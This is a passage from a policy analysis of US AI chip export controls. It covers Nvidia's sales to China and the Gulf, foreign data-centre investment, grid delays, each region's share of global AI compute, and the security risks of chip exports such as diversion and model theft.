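In late 2025, Huang estimated that China could be worth about $50 billion a year to Nvidia. That is more than the UAE's full reported allowance would bring in, even at the higher price, and several times what Qatar could spend in a year.

Washington relaxed its controls on China too, though much less. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for some chips with case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it moves data to and from memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100, qualifies with a processing performance of about 15,800. The GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast, so it does not qualify.

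Under the rule, an exporter must certify that its sales to China won't delay any order from a customer in the United States, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before they leave. Approved buyers in the UAE import chips without an application, so the exporter doesn't have to sign an equivalent certificate and can lawfully fill their orders even if that makes American customers wait longer.

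The rule caps a product's shipments to China at half of its American shipments, and this limit could also become tighter in practice. If Nvidia has shipped 600,000 H200s in the United States, it could send 300,000 to China. American buyers are moving to Blackwell and Rubin, so American shipments of the H200 will grow slowly, and so will the number that China can buy.

Nvidia's forecasts in August (Nvidia, 2026) and November assumed no sales of data centre computing products to China. Some licensed chips may still have gone there, since a company can leave uncertain sales out of its forecast. But sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had earlier designed for China, fell to about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025 because large orders never arrived.

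The Gulf is a much smaller potential market than China, but its governments want American chips and have the money to pay for them, so Nvidia may earn more from the Gulf than from China in the next few years. Little of Nvidia's present growth comes from relaxed controls, since its revenue doubled in a year when China contributed very little and the Gulf was only beginning to receive chips.

### Do Gulf sales keep Huawei out?

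Supporters of exports to the Gulf argue that if the United States refuses to sell, Gulf states will buy from Huawei and build their AI industries on Chinese technology. For that to happen, Huawei must have enough chips to spare, and Gulf buyers must prefer them to waiting for American ones.

Huawei had few AI chips to spare for export when Washington began relaxing the controls. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. Its entire output would have covered less than half of the UAE's reported yearly allowance of American chips, and Huawei's chips were slower. Huawei has probably increased production since, so limited supply is becoming a weaker reason to discount the threat of competition from Huawei.

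Better evidence comes from G42 and Humain, which waited for American licences until November 2025 and did not fill their data centres with Huawei chips in the meantime. They may have waited only because they expected Washington to agree, and a permanent refusal might have pushed them towards China. G42 also wanted to keep its American partners, who had pressed it to reduce its Chinese ties.

Much of the planned capacity would never have used Huawei chips. If Microsoft and OpenAI couldn't import Nvidia chips into Abu Dhabi, they would build elsewhere rather than run their services on Huawei's. The argument about losing sales to Huawei therefore applies mainly to chips for G42, Humain and Qai, which are a minority of the UAE's reported allowance and a third of Qatar's.

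For those buyers, the first purchase could affect later ones. Kerravala argues that Nvidia's real advantage is the systems, software and supply chain around its chips. A company that has written its software for Nvidia would have to rework and test it before moving to Huawei, so it is more likely to choose Nvidia again when the chips need replacing. This seems to me the best argument for selling early, even when the sale adds little to Nvidia's revenue.

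The shortage weakens the argument that exporting American chips keeps Huawei out of markets worldwide. If Nvidia can't increase its output, supplying Riyadh with enough chips to keep Huawei out leaves fewer for buyers elsewhere. Some of those buyers will be in countries where Huawei is also trying to sell, and a longer wait for Nvidia's chips gives them more reason to consider Huawei's.

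## Data-centre investment in countries outside the Gulf

The US decision to drop the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 changed more for India, Malaysia and Poland than for the Gulf. Companies in those three countries had needed no licence for AI chips before the rule, and they needed none once BIS stopped enforcing it. But the planned national caps had never taken effect, and American cloud companies could have built large data centres even with the caps in place. In much of the world, delays in getting power from the grid are now a bigger obstacle than American export rules.

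### Who still needs a licence

The law firm Pillsbury pointed out in 2026 that the unenforced Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, which left each company to judge the risk of ignoring it.

Exporters were also unsure how much BIS had stopped enforcing. The Diffusion Rule had moved an older requirement, which covered the most powerful chips for Chinese-owned companies, into the same part of the regulations as the new worldwide one, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore might have seemed free to buy these chips. On 31 May 2026, BIS clarified that it still enforced the older requirement for Chinese-owned companies anywhere, but would not enforce the new one for other buyers.

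Until further notice, the guidance let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using and servicing chips they already had, but Rosenbaum and Levitt note that BIS did not define "bona fide". BIS also reminded companies how to report their own violations, which Mondaq interprets as a possible sign of stricter enforcement.

BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. A buyer outside the United States now needs a licence for the most advanced chips in three main cases:

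- The chips are going to a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5 that is not also in one of the two favoured groups, A:5 and A:6. When this requirement began in 2023, it covered Armenia, Kazakhstan, Egypt and Pakistan as well as the Gulf states.
- The buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau.
- The chips are for a data centre that will provide large amounts of compute to companies from those places.

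An Indian or Polish company with no Chinese owner and no large Chinese customer can buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell it. Access to chips depends on the investor as well as the location. The largest new foreign project in Latin America in 2025 was a $41 billion data centre in Brazil, according to UNCTAD's *International investment trends* (2026), a chapter of the UN trade and development agency's yearly investment report. Brazil no longer faces a cap, but the investor, TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, would need a licence to install advanced American chips there.

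### What the caps would have stopped

The basic cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027. A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the cap would have allowed about 20,000 GB300s, which need about 40 megawatts at 2 kilowatts each. Security assurances from a country's government would have doubled its cap to about 80 megawatts of GB300s, which is still less than one 100-megawatt data centre would use.

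Authorised American cloud companies could install much more, because each could place up to 7% of its AI computing power in a capped country without using any of the national cap. Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. It could therefore have placed nearly 2% of the world total in India alone, compared with the less than 5% held by the whole European Union.

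The caps would therefore have hurt local companies and smaller cloud providers most, unless they got separate approval. Investment by Google or Microsoft after May 2025 is weak evidence that the repeal mattered.

### Five countries compared

All five countries below were in the Diffusion Rule's middle group. The third column assumes the buyer has no Chinese owner or large Chinese customer.

| Country | Under the 2025 tiers | Licence needed now? | A large project announced before the repeal | A large project announced after it |
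|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Capped | No | Microsoft, $3 billion | Alphabet, $14.5 billion |
| Malaysia | Capped | No | Microsoft, $2.2 billion | Microsoft, another group of data centres in Johor |
| Israel | Capped | No | Nvidia, $500 million | More than 200,000 Nvidia chips by 2030 |
| Poland | Capped | No | Microsoft, $700 million | Joint bid with the Baltic states for an EU computing centre |
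| Armenia | Capped | Yes | None of this size known | Firebird, $500 million, later raised to $4 billion |

**India** has a large market, many engineers and fast-growing demand for cloud services. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced its project five months after the repeal, but could probably have built it within its 7% limit. India also offers a 20-year tax holiday, announced in February 2026, to foreign data centre operators that serve customers abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that this could save a 100-megawatt centre more than half a billion dollars, about as much as it would gain by opening a year earlier. The tax holiday came too late to explain Alphabet's decision, unless the company expected it.

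India's weakness is its grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre that relies on the grid there takes 39 months to get power. Transmission lines between states typically take 30 to 36 months to build, and disputes over land often add years. India ranks fifth of the ten countries in their model, but would rank second if it could build a year faster.

**Malaysia's** data-centre boom began well before the repeal. Singapore, which is short of land and power, stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022. Developers moved across the strait to the Malaysian state of Johor, where both were cheaper. Microsoft and Google each announced investments of about $2 billion in Malaysia in May 2024, when no American cap on chip exports was expected.

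Chinese companies, including ByteDance, rent a lot of computing power in Malaysia. The November 2026 control on serving these customers could therefore reduce demand for new data centres there. American policy is now stricter for operators that depend on Chinese customers than it was before the Diffusion Rule.

**Israel** has the plan that the caps would most clearly have obstructed. Nvidia and its partners intend to use more than 200,000 Blackwell and Rubin chips there by 2030, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). Even if all were Blackwells, they would have about ten times the computing power the basic cap allowed. However, the caps covered only the years to 2027, and the US government might have raised them later.

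The headline adds Israel's chips to Qatar's 300,000, but Qatar's figure is the most that Washington has agreed to authorise, while Israel's is a plan by the seller and its partners. Israel is in export-control country group D:4, like Qatar, but it is also in A:6, so its buyers generally don't need a licence. At 2 kilowatts each, 200,000 chips would need 400 megawatts, and it is unclear how much of that Israel has ready. The plan also has reasons unrelated to export rules, since Nvidia employs thousands of engineers in Israel and many technology companies there could use the chips.

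**Poland** objected to its place in the middle group, because the rule gave Germany and nine other EU members better access than the remaining 17. Microsoft still announced a $700 million investment there in February 2025, a month after the rule came out. A Polish company that needed more chips could have rented them in Germany, within the same European market. There is little sign that the repeal changed Poland's position much.

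**Armenia** is in D:1, so chip exports there still need licences. Firebird, an AI cloud company with American and Armenian founders, announced its first data centre there in June 2025 and received US approval that November. It later reported plans for about 50,000 GB300s, more than the Diffusion Rule's higher cap would have allowed. The repeal may therefore have made a bigger licence possible, as it did for G42 and Humain. But the US also had a diplomatic reason to approve the licence. In August 2025, it hosted a peace summit between Armenia and Azerbaijan, where it signed an agreement with Armenia to cooperate on AI and semiconductors.

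Israel and Armenia therefore offer the best evidence that the repeal made larger projects possible. Demand, land and the plans of American cloud companies explain most of what happened in the other three countries.

### Where cross-border investment went

In *greenfield* investment, a foreign company builds something new instead of buying an existing business. Foreign companies announced more than $270 billion of greenfield data centre projects in 2025, over a fifth of the total for all industries, according to UNCTAD's *Global FDI up 14% in 2025* (2026). Investment in the wider category of AI infrastructure and related technologies grew from less than $50 billion in 2020 to almost $350 billion in 2025, according to UNCTAD's *International investment in a turbulent era* (2026).

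The table shows the ten countries that attracted the most data centre investment from abroad in the first nine months of 2025.

| Host country | Announced investment | Place in the Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| France | $69 billion | Favoured |
| United States | $29 billion | Not applicable |
| South Korea | $21 billion | Favoured |
| Brazil | $10 billion | Capped |
| Spain | $9 billion | Favoured |
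| Thailand | $9 billion | Capped |
| India | $7 billion | Capped |
| Italy | $5 billion | Favoured |
| Malaysia | $4 billion | Capped |
| Norway | $4 billion | Favoured |

The four capped countries received $30 billion, or 18% of the $167 billion that went to the top ten. The rest still went to countries that had never faced a cap. Two projects account for most of the French total. MGX planned to spend $43 billion on its campus near Paris, and Brookfield $16 billion. Both announced their plans in February 2025, before the repeal.

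The full-year figures look better for the formerly capped countries. Alphabet's project is twice India's total for the first nine months, and ByteDance's is four times Brazil's total for the same period. Because a single announcement can greatly change a country's figures, they are a poor measure of a rule change's effect.

Companies may also delay, shrink or cancel the projects they have announced, according to UNCTAD, and cost estimates vary widely. The $43 billion figure for MGX's French campus, for example, is more than four times the lowest estimate.

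The table also understates the importance of the United States, because it counts only foreign investment and so excludes American companies' projects at home. About three quarters of the world's high-performance AI computing power was in the United States in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

Developing economies receive just over a third of greenfield investment in the digital economy, and this share has hardly changed since 2000. The UN counts rich places such as Singapore and the UAE as developing, so the share is a weak measure of investment in poorer countries. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries received only about 10% of greenfield investment in AI, semiconductors and other strategic sectors between 2020 and 2025, compared with more than 20% in other sectors. India, a lower-middle-income country, received 8% of the AI investment. Few of the others can have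 received much, although most of them no longer face a cap on the chips they can import.

The latest figures cover all industries, not just data centres. According to UNCTAD (2026), international investment rose in the first half of 2026 while the number of new projects continued to fall. EconoTimes' *Developing Economies See 8% FDI Rise as Project Announcements Fall* (2026) gives the increase in investment as 37% worldwide and 8% in developing economies.

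### Germany and the EU's gigafactories

Germany was in the Diffusion Rule's favoured group, and chip sales to ordinary buyers there have never needed a licence, but it comes last in the Carnegie model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre takes 42 months to get power in Germany, 18 months longer than in the United States. A delay of that length costs a $10 billion data centre about $840 million.

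The German grid is one of the most congested in Europe, and some developers are reportedly going to Belgium instead. American companies often avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power on site, usually with gas turbines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that without this option, American building times would be closer to Germany's.

Free access to chips doesn't shorten any of this. A German developer's problem is getting electricity to the building. If anything, it has less reason than a Saudi developer to worry about chips, because it can order them when the building is nearly ready.

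Strong demand can make up for a slow grid, as in South Korea. Time to power there is 40 months, almost as long as in Germany, but the country was the third-largest host in UNCTAD's table. One possible reason is that cloud companies charge 23% more for an older generation of Nvidia chips in South Korea than in most other countries in the model. If it lasted, a price difference of that size would easily outweigh the effect of a 16-month delay on a data centre's value. However, the price comparison covers only chips that run finished models, and more building could bring prices down.

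The EU's main public programme has also moved slowly. The European Commission promised up to five *AI gigafactories*, large computing centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. In June 2025, it received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. That month, OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips. By December, the campus was running an estimated 100,000, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. The Commission later delayed the call, and by June 2026 nobody had begun building a gigafactory.

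The plan had grown by November 2026, when Xinhua reported that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was planning seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, or roughly $5 billion each. But 100,000 chips need about 200 megawatts, and a fully equipped data centre of that size costs very roughly $8 billion, so the centres would have to be smaller than first planned or need more money from elsewhere.

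Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the EU's long planning process to produce data centres more slowly than private companies would. They see more promise in reforms that shorten the wait for power. France has identified 12 sites where it has already handled land permits, and four near power stations that could get a grid connection almost immediately. Other governments could charge companies for their place in the queue for power. Industry insiders say that about two thirds of data centre power requests disappear when developers have to pay, which leaves more room for serious projects.

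### Do Gulf projects displace projects elsewhere?

While chips are scarce, most of those sold to Gulf projects would otherwise go to buyers in other countries. But the Gulf's share of Nvidia's sales is so small that even if this were true of every chip, construction in India or Europe would hardly slow. Gulf orders for turbines and large transformers, which are also in short supply, could delay particular projects elsewhere.

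As chip production grows, the Gulf should add more data centre investment than it displaces from other countries, because it can supply powered sites and money that would otherwise be lacking. It generates too little electricity to host most of the world's new data centres. Gulf countries generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than half as much as India. Running the planned 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus at full power all year would take about 44 terawatt-hours, or more than 5% of the region's output.

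Many customers also can't move their work to the Gulf. Some countries require certain data to stay within their borders, and services that need very fast responses have to run near their users. The Gulf and other countries compete most for work that can run anywhere, such as training models or processing large batches of data overnight. India and the Gulf both want foreign customers for this work, so a large contract in one may well lead to a smaller data centre in the other.

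Gulf investors also fund data centres in other countries. The UAE provided 9% of cross-border greenfield investment in AI between 2020 and 2025, the third-largest share after the United States and the EU. MGX's project in France is three times the size of Alphabet's in India.

The war could reduce this investment. UNCTAD warns that a long war could lead Gulf governments to spend more on rebuilding and strategic infrastructure at home, leaving less to invest in developing countries in Asia and Africa. A shortage of Gulf capital could hurt those countries more than the loss of the relatively few chips that Gulf data centres take from the global supply.

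## How far the location of frontier compute could shift

In 2025 the United States hosted about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing power, China 14% and the European Union less than 5%, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If Gulf buyers used in full every chip allowance they are known or reported to have, the region would host roughly 3% of the world total by the end of 2028. American companies would probably own most of those chips.

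### Where the chips are now

The 2025 shares closely match Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters, in which China had 15% that May. The database relies on public reports about individual clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the study that introduced it, estimated that it covered only 10–20% of the total performance of such clusters worldwide. The country shares in the database could be wrong if companies in some countries disclose less than those in others.

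In October 2026 Epoch AI released a dataset based on customs records and domestic chip production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, by this method, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China and the other 18% in the rest of the world. The US share is nearly the same as the one given by a quite different method.

China's share is less certain, partly because of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, but the number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

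Estimates of who owns the world's AI compute also depend on the unit. Chinese customers own 11.5% measured by the electricity it needs, but only about 5% by computing power, because Chinese chips are less efficient (Europe 2031, *Compute Forecast*, 2026). Neither figure includes smuggled chips.

### Four meanings of location

Suppose Oracle installs its own chips in a G42-owned building in Abu Dhabi and rents them to OpenAI, which uses them to answer questions from people in India. There are then several ways to define where this compute is located.

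| Question | Answer in this example | American share worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the building? | UAE | 72% of compute added since 2022 |
| Who owns the chips? | An American company | At least 71% |
| Who uses them? | An American company with Indian customers | At least a third |
| Which government can cut them off? | The United States and the UAE | No single measure |

The ownership figure counts only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The figure does not measure where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad, and that chips owned by Chinese companies are mostly in China.

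Users are harder to track because many AI developers rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. The five largest American-owned AI labs together used computing power equal to about 6.1 million H100s in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That was about 36% of the worldwide total of 17.1 million given in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The rest does other work, such as choosing advertisements or running smaller companies' models.

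In the Abu Dhabi example, the Emirati government could cut the power or seize the building. The US government could order Oracle to stop the service, or block replacement chips and wait for the old ones to become obsolete. OpenAI could withhold updates, and its model would soon fall behind. A hostile government can also cut off compute that it neither hosts nor owns, as Iran did to Amazon's cloud region in Bahrain.

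Relaxed export controls change the first answer in the table much more than the second, because American companies will operate most of the chips allowed in Qatar and probably most of those in the UAE.

### The Gulf's share in 2028

Calculating the Gulf's future share requires an assumption about growth elsewhere. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts to run at once, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031, a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, forecasts that the total will reach about 370 gigawatts by 2031. In its forecast, yearly growth slows from a factor of 2.2 today to 1.25, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

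The calculation here assumes growth by factors of 2.2 in 2026, 1.9 in 2027 and 1.6 in 2028, which is broadly consistent with that forecast:

30 GW × 2.2 × 1.9 × 1.6 ≈ 200 GW

The total stays the same in all three cases, assuming that every chip sent to the Gulf is one that another buyer doesn't get.

Epoch AI multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to include servers, cooling and other overheads. A Blackwell chip rated at 1.2 kilowatts therefore counts as 3 kilowatts. The Gulf figures below also use 3 kilowatts per chip, rather than the 2 kilowatts used earlier for individual sites, so that both sides of the comparison include similar overheads.

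| Case | Gulf capacity, end of 2028 | Share of 200 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Only chips already delivered | About 0.25 GW | 0.1% |
| Current ceilings filled | 6.4 GW | 3.2% |
| All announced campuses built | 13.3 GW | 6.7% |

This estimate counts only chips already delivered. Nobody has published that number, so the estimate assumes that G42, Humain and Microsoft have received every chip covered by their known licences from before July 2026, which is probably too many. But it leaves out AMD's chips in Saudi Arabia and any chips that approved buyers in the UAE have imported since July. Even twice as many chips would give the Gulf only 0.25% of the world total.

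This case assumes that **current ceilings are filled**. The UAE rule has no ceiling, so it uses the reported 500,000 chips a year, or about 1.8 million from May 2025 to the end of 2028. Qatar's 300,000 and Humain's 35,000 bring the total to 2.1 million. If the UAE can't carry over its unused allowance from 2025 and 2026, the Gulf's share of world capacity falls to about 2%. Gulf companies would own about 500,000 of the 2.1 million chips, or 0.7% of world capacity, if American companies bought the rest.

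If all the announced campuses were built, they would hold about 4.4 million chips, twice as many as the known ceilings allow, so Saudi Arabia would need much larger licences. This total covers the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus, the Ajman data centre and Humain's Saudi sites, including its planned 6-gigawatt campus and the xAI project. It includes nothing for Qatar, which has no campus of known size. The campuses couldn't all open by 2028, because several have barely got past planning.

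A more realistic estimate is about 1.6 gigawatts, or 0.8%. Even this assumes that Khazna completes the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi by the end of 2028, and that Humain's first phases and its programmes with Nvidia and AMD stay on schedule.

If world capacity instead kept growing by a factor of 2.2 every year, it would reach about 320 gigawatts, and the Gulf's share would be only 2% even with all ceilings filled. *Artificial intelligence*, by the property consultancy Knight Frank, forecasts only 27 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2028, which would raise that share to nearly a quarter. But the forecast starts from about 8 gigawatts in 2025, when chipmakers had already sold enough chips to use 30 gigawatts, so it seems to count a narrower category of data centres.

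Measuring in gigawatts also slightly understates the Gulf's share of computing power. The world's AI chips at the end of 2025 provided the equivalent of about 570,000 H100s per gigawatt, compared with nearly 1.3 million per gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, based on Epoch AI's estimate. The difference should mostly disappear by 2028, because most chips everywhere will be new by then.

Europe 2031 projects that the American share will fall to slightly below 70% by 2031, with 15% in China, 5% in Europe and 11% in the rest of the world. The Gulf has to share that 11% with India, South Korea, Canada, Brazil and others, several of which have also announced gigawatt-scale projects. Forecasts for China are especially uncertain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) left China out of a chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

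### How Gulf sites compare with the largest clusters

A country can have a small share of the world's compute and still host one of the few clusters large enough to train a leading model. In November 2026, the largest AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's campus in Abilene had 824.

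Khazna's first two buildings in Abu Dhabi have 200 megawatts of capacity. With chips installed, they should provide as much computing power as 253,000 H100s, which would have made them the world's most powerful AI data centre in the spring of 2025. The New Carlisle data centre passed that level in June 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the record for computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2024.

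The full first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would match the present size of the New Carlisle site, but about two years later. By then, Microsoft expects to have completed a site of nearly 2.3 gigawatts in Wisconsin. A single 5-gigawatt campus would be more than twice the size of the Wisconsin site, but Emirati planners will probably spread the later phases over several locations.

China is also far behind in the size of individual sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November report on Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which has an estimated 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

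### Training models and answering questions

During training, thousands of chips each work on part of the data, then combine their results before the next step. They repeat this many times, and one slow connection can hold up the whole run, so developers want as many chips as possible in one place, or in a few places with very fast links between them. Distance from customers doesn't matter, because no customer is waiting for a reply.

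Answering a question takes far fewer chips than training a model, so a company can spread this work over many medium-sized sites. Distance matters a little more, however. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 32 milliseconds to reach a site 3,200 kilometres away and return, and at least 130 to go from Virginia to Mumbai and back. A person talking to a voice assistant might notice the difference, but someone waiting several seconds for a written answer would not. The Gulf's position between Europe, Africa and Asia is therefore a fairly small advantage for most AI services.

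Developers have reason to keep training in their home country to protect their secrets. A training site holds a developer's methods, data and unfinished models, and many of the developer's engineers need access to them. A site that only runs finished models reveals less about how they were built, but it still needs a complete copy of each model, which someone could steal.

OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Much of a leading developer's work therefore doesn't need the world's largest site, and a few hundred megawatts in Abu Dhabi would be useful for it.

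Abu Dhabi's first gigawatt would also be large enough to train capable models. It would have the equivalent of more than a million H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million could train dozens of models at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. G42 could use part of this capacity to train good models of its own, although companies with larger clusters would have an advantage in building the best ones.

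Serving foreign users still seems the most likely main use, although Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the first gigawatt could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models, Reuters reports. OpenAI served around a billion people in 2025 with roughly half of a fleet that reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of the year. Even if each of the UAE's approximately 11 million inhabitants used AI ten times as heavily as OpenAI's average user, they would need only about a tenth of a gigawatt.

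### Grid queues and local votes in the United States

The slow expansion of the US power grid gives American developers good reason to look abroad. Connecting a new power source to the grid took five years on average in 2023, compared with less than two between 2000 and 2007, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The United States built only about 700 miles of new transmission lines a year between 2017 and 2021, down from 2,000 in the preceding five years. Data centres can connect faster than new power plants, but they need the electricity those plants would supply.

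Data centres can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site, as SpaceX's Colossus site in Tennessee does with about 460 megawatts of gas turbines. But on-site generation becomes difficult for sites of several gigawatts, and gas turbines add to air pollution, one of the main complaints of local opponents.

Voters sided with those opponents in nearly every one of 41 local ballot measures in ten states on 3 November 2026, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents also objected to water use and rising electricity bills, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

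Rainey (2026) reports in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies* that President Trump urged communities to reconsider data centres, arguing that they would lower local taxes and bring their own electricity. At the same news conference, Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build abroad.

The votes will probably move projects within the United States before they move many overseas. A developer that loses in one county can try another, and companies have already started building the sites that will be the largest in 2028. The five largest sites that Epoch AI tracks are all American and should together have 9.1 gigawatts of computing equipment when complete, more than the Gulf would have if it reached all its ceilings. Local opposition is more likely to affect projects that would open after 2028.

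An extra year's delay across the whole United States would matter more. In the Carnegie model, it would drop the country from second to fifth place, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The Gulf would have to compete for the displaced projects with three countries that are not in a war zone. If the war delayed construction in the UAE by 18 months, the UAE would fall to fourth place.

### Who should host the compute?

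The US government presents Gulf data centres as an extension of American technology. The U.S. Department of Commerce described the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi as the largest deployment of its kind outside the United States, with G42 leading a consortium that includes American partners. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds chip* (2026) describes cooperation with Israel, the UAE and Qatar as part of Washington's effort to blunt China's technological edge. On this view, exporting chips lets American companies use Gulf land, power and money while the region comes to depend on American hardware.

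The ownership figures support this argument. If the ceilings are filled as planned, American companies would own about three quarters of the chips in the Gulf. Gulf owners would also need new American chips every few years to stay competitive.

Just Security disagrees, arguing that the administration "handed away" control over compute, potentially one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, and got little in return. Without licences that carry security conditions, the US government has less information about approved buyers' data centres and less legal authority over them. The UAE, meanwhile, has gained influence over American AI policy. A host government can also tax, inspect and regulate a data centre, and an American company that has spent billions there can't easily leave.

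How much this matters depends partly on how much compute the Gulf could withhold. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare compute to oil and argue that a country could cause real harm by taking even a single-digit share of the world's supply offline. But the comparison is weaker while compute is growing so quickly. Under the growth assumed above, the world would add about 75 gigawatts in 2028, so losing all 6.4 gigawatts in the Gulf would set the world back by about one month of growth.

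An individual company could suffer much more. A gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would equal more than half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. That fleet has been tripling every year, so OpenAI would depend less on one such site over time if it kept building elsewhere. A smaller developer that put most of its compute in one Gulf country would face the greatest danger.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues would prefer allied democracies to host more of the world's compute. They argue that host governments will help decide which safety tests AI systems must pass and what people may use them for. They also expect advanced AI to help authoritarian rulers by making surveillance cheaper and reducing their dependence on workers who might demand political rights. And they fear that governments that suppress bad news are more likely to cause a catastrophic accident.

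The argument about safety rules depends on the size of a country's share of frontier compute, so it is a good reason to care who hosts the largest clusters. The argument about surveillance is less relevant to where those clusters go, because a government could probably monitor its population with a small fraction of a gigawatt, and the UAE already has the buildings for that. Building OpenAI's next campus in Canada instead of Abu Dhabi wouldn't remove this ability.

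Many allies build slowly, which is the practical objection to relying on them. Getting power to a data centre takes an estimated 34 months in Britain, less than in South Korea or Germany but a year more than in the UAE before the war. Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle. Phillips-Robins and colleagues answer that reforms to permits and grid queues could shorten build times at little public cost. In their model, Finland and Canada already come close to the United States.

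A larger European share of compute would also come mostly out of the United States' share. Europe 2031 considers a scenario in which Europe raises its share to 15% by 2031 instead of 5%. About nine of the ten extra percentage points would come from the United States and 1.5 from China, while the rest of the world, including the Gulf, would lose only slightly. Most of the new European capacity would not open until 2030 or 2031, so American companies that run out of sites before then would still have to look elsewhere.

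Washington could combine some Gulf sites with a larger number in allied countries. This would be consistent with the view of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who object to relying *solely* on Gulf autocracies. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends replacing separate transactions with a general American framework for AI infrastructure abroad. Such a framework could set the same security conditions for a data centre in Abu Dhabi as for one in Finland. At present, the conditions in the Gulf depend on what each country negotiated and when.

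## Security worries and the risk that access is withdrawn

Exporting AI chips to the Gulf creates three main security risks. Buyers could pass the chips on to China, Chinese companies could use them remotely, and spies could copy the AI models that run on them. US officials managed these risks mostly through conditions on export licences, and approved buyers in the UAE have not needed licences since July 2026. A serious breach could lead Washington to withdraw access to the chips. On plausible assumptions, even a one in fifteen chance of withdrawal would cancel the peacetime advantage of building in the UAE.

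| Risk | Conditions in the Qatar deal | Approved UAE buyers since July 2026 | What applies in both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Physical security and monitoring by BIS | No licence conditions | Licences for Chinese-owned companies; end-use controls |
| Remote access | Limits on remote access; customer checks | No licence conditions | November 2026 control on large Chinese customers |
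| Theft of models | Physical and remote access security | No licence conditions | Mainly the companies' own security |

### Diversion

The best evidence of diversion comes from South-East Asia. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, helped divert AI technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Chinese trade records suggest that some came through Malaysia.

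The evidence about the Gulf is thinner and mostly concerns relationships rather than chip shipments. Just Security mentions G42's reported ties to Huawei and US intelligence agencies' warnings about the UAE's wider relationship with China. Neither shows that a Gulf data centre has passed on American chips. But the Gulf's record so far is not very reassuring, because until 2026 it had few of the newest chips to pass on.

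Stealing chips from a working AI data centre would be difficult. Nvidia's newest racks weigh more than a tonne and connect to the building's cooling pipes, so an American tenant would soon notice a missing one. Diverting chips before they reach the building would be easier, for example by ordering more than the site needs and selling the rest. Officials can detect this if buyers have to report what they receive and install. The November 2025 licences for G42 and Humain come with reporting requirements, but G42's purchases under the July rule do not.

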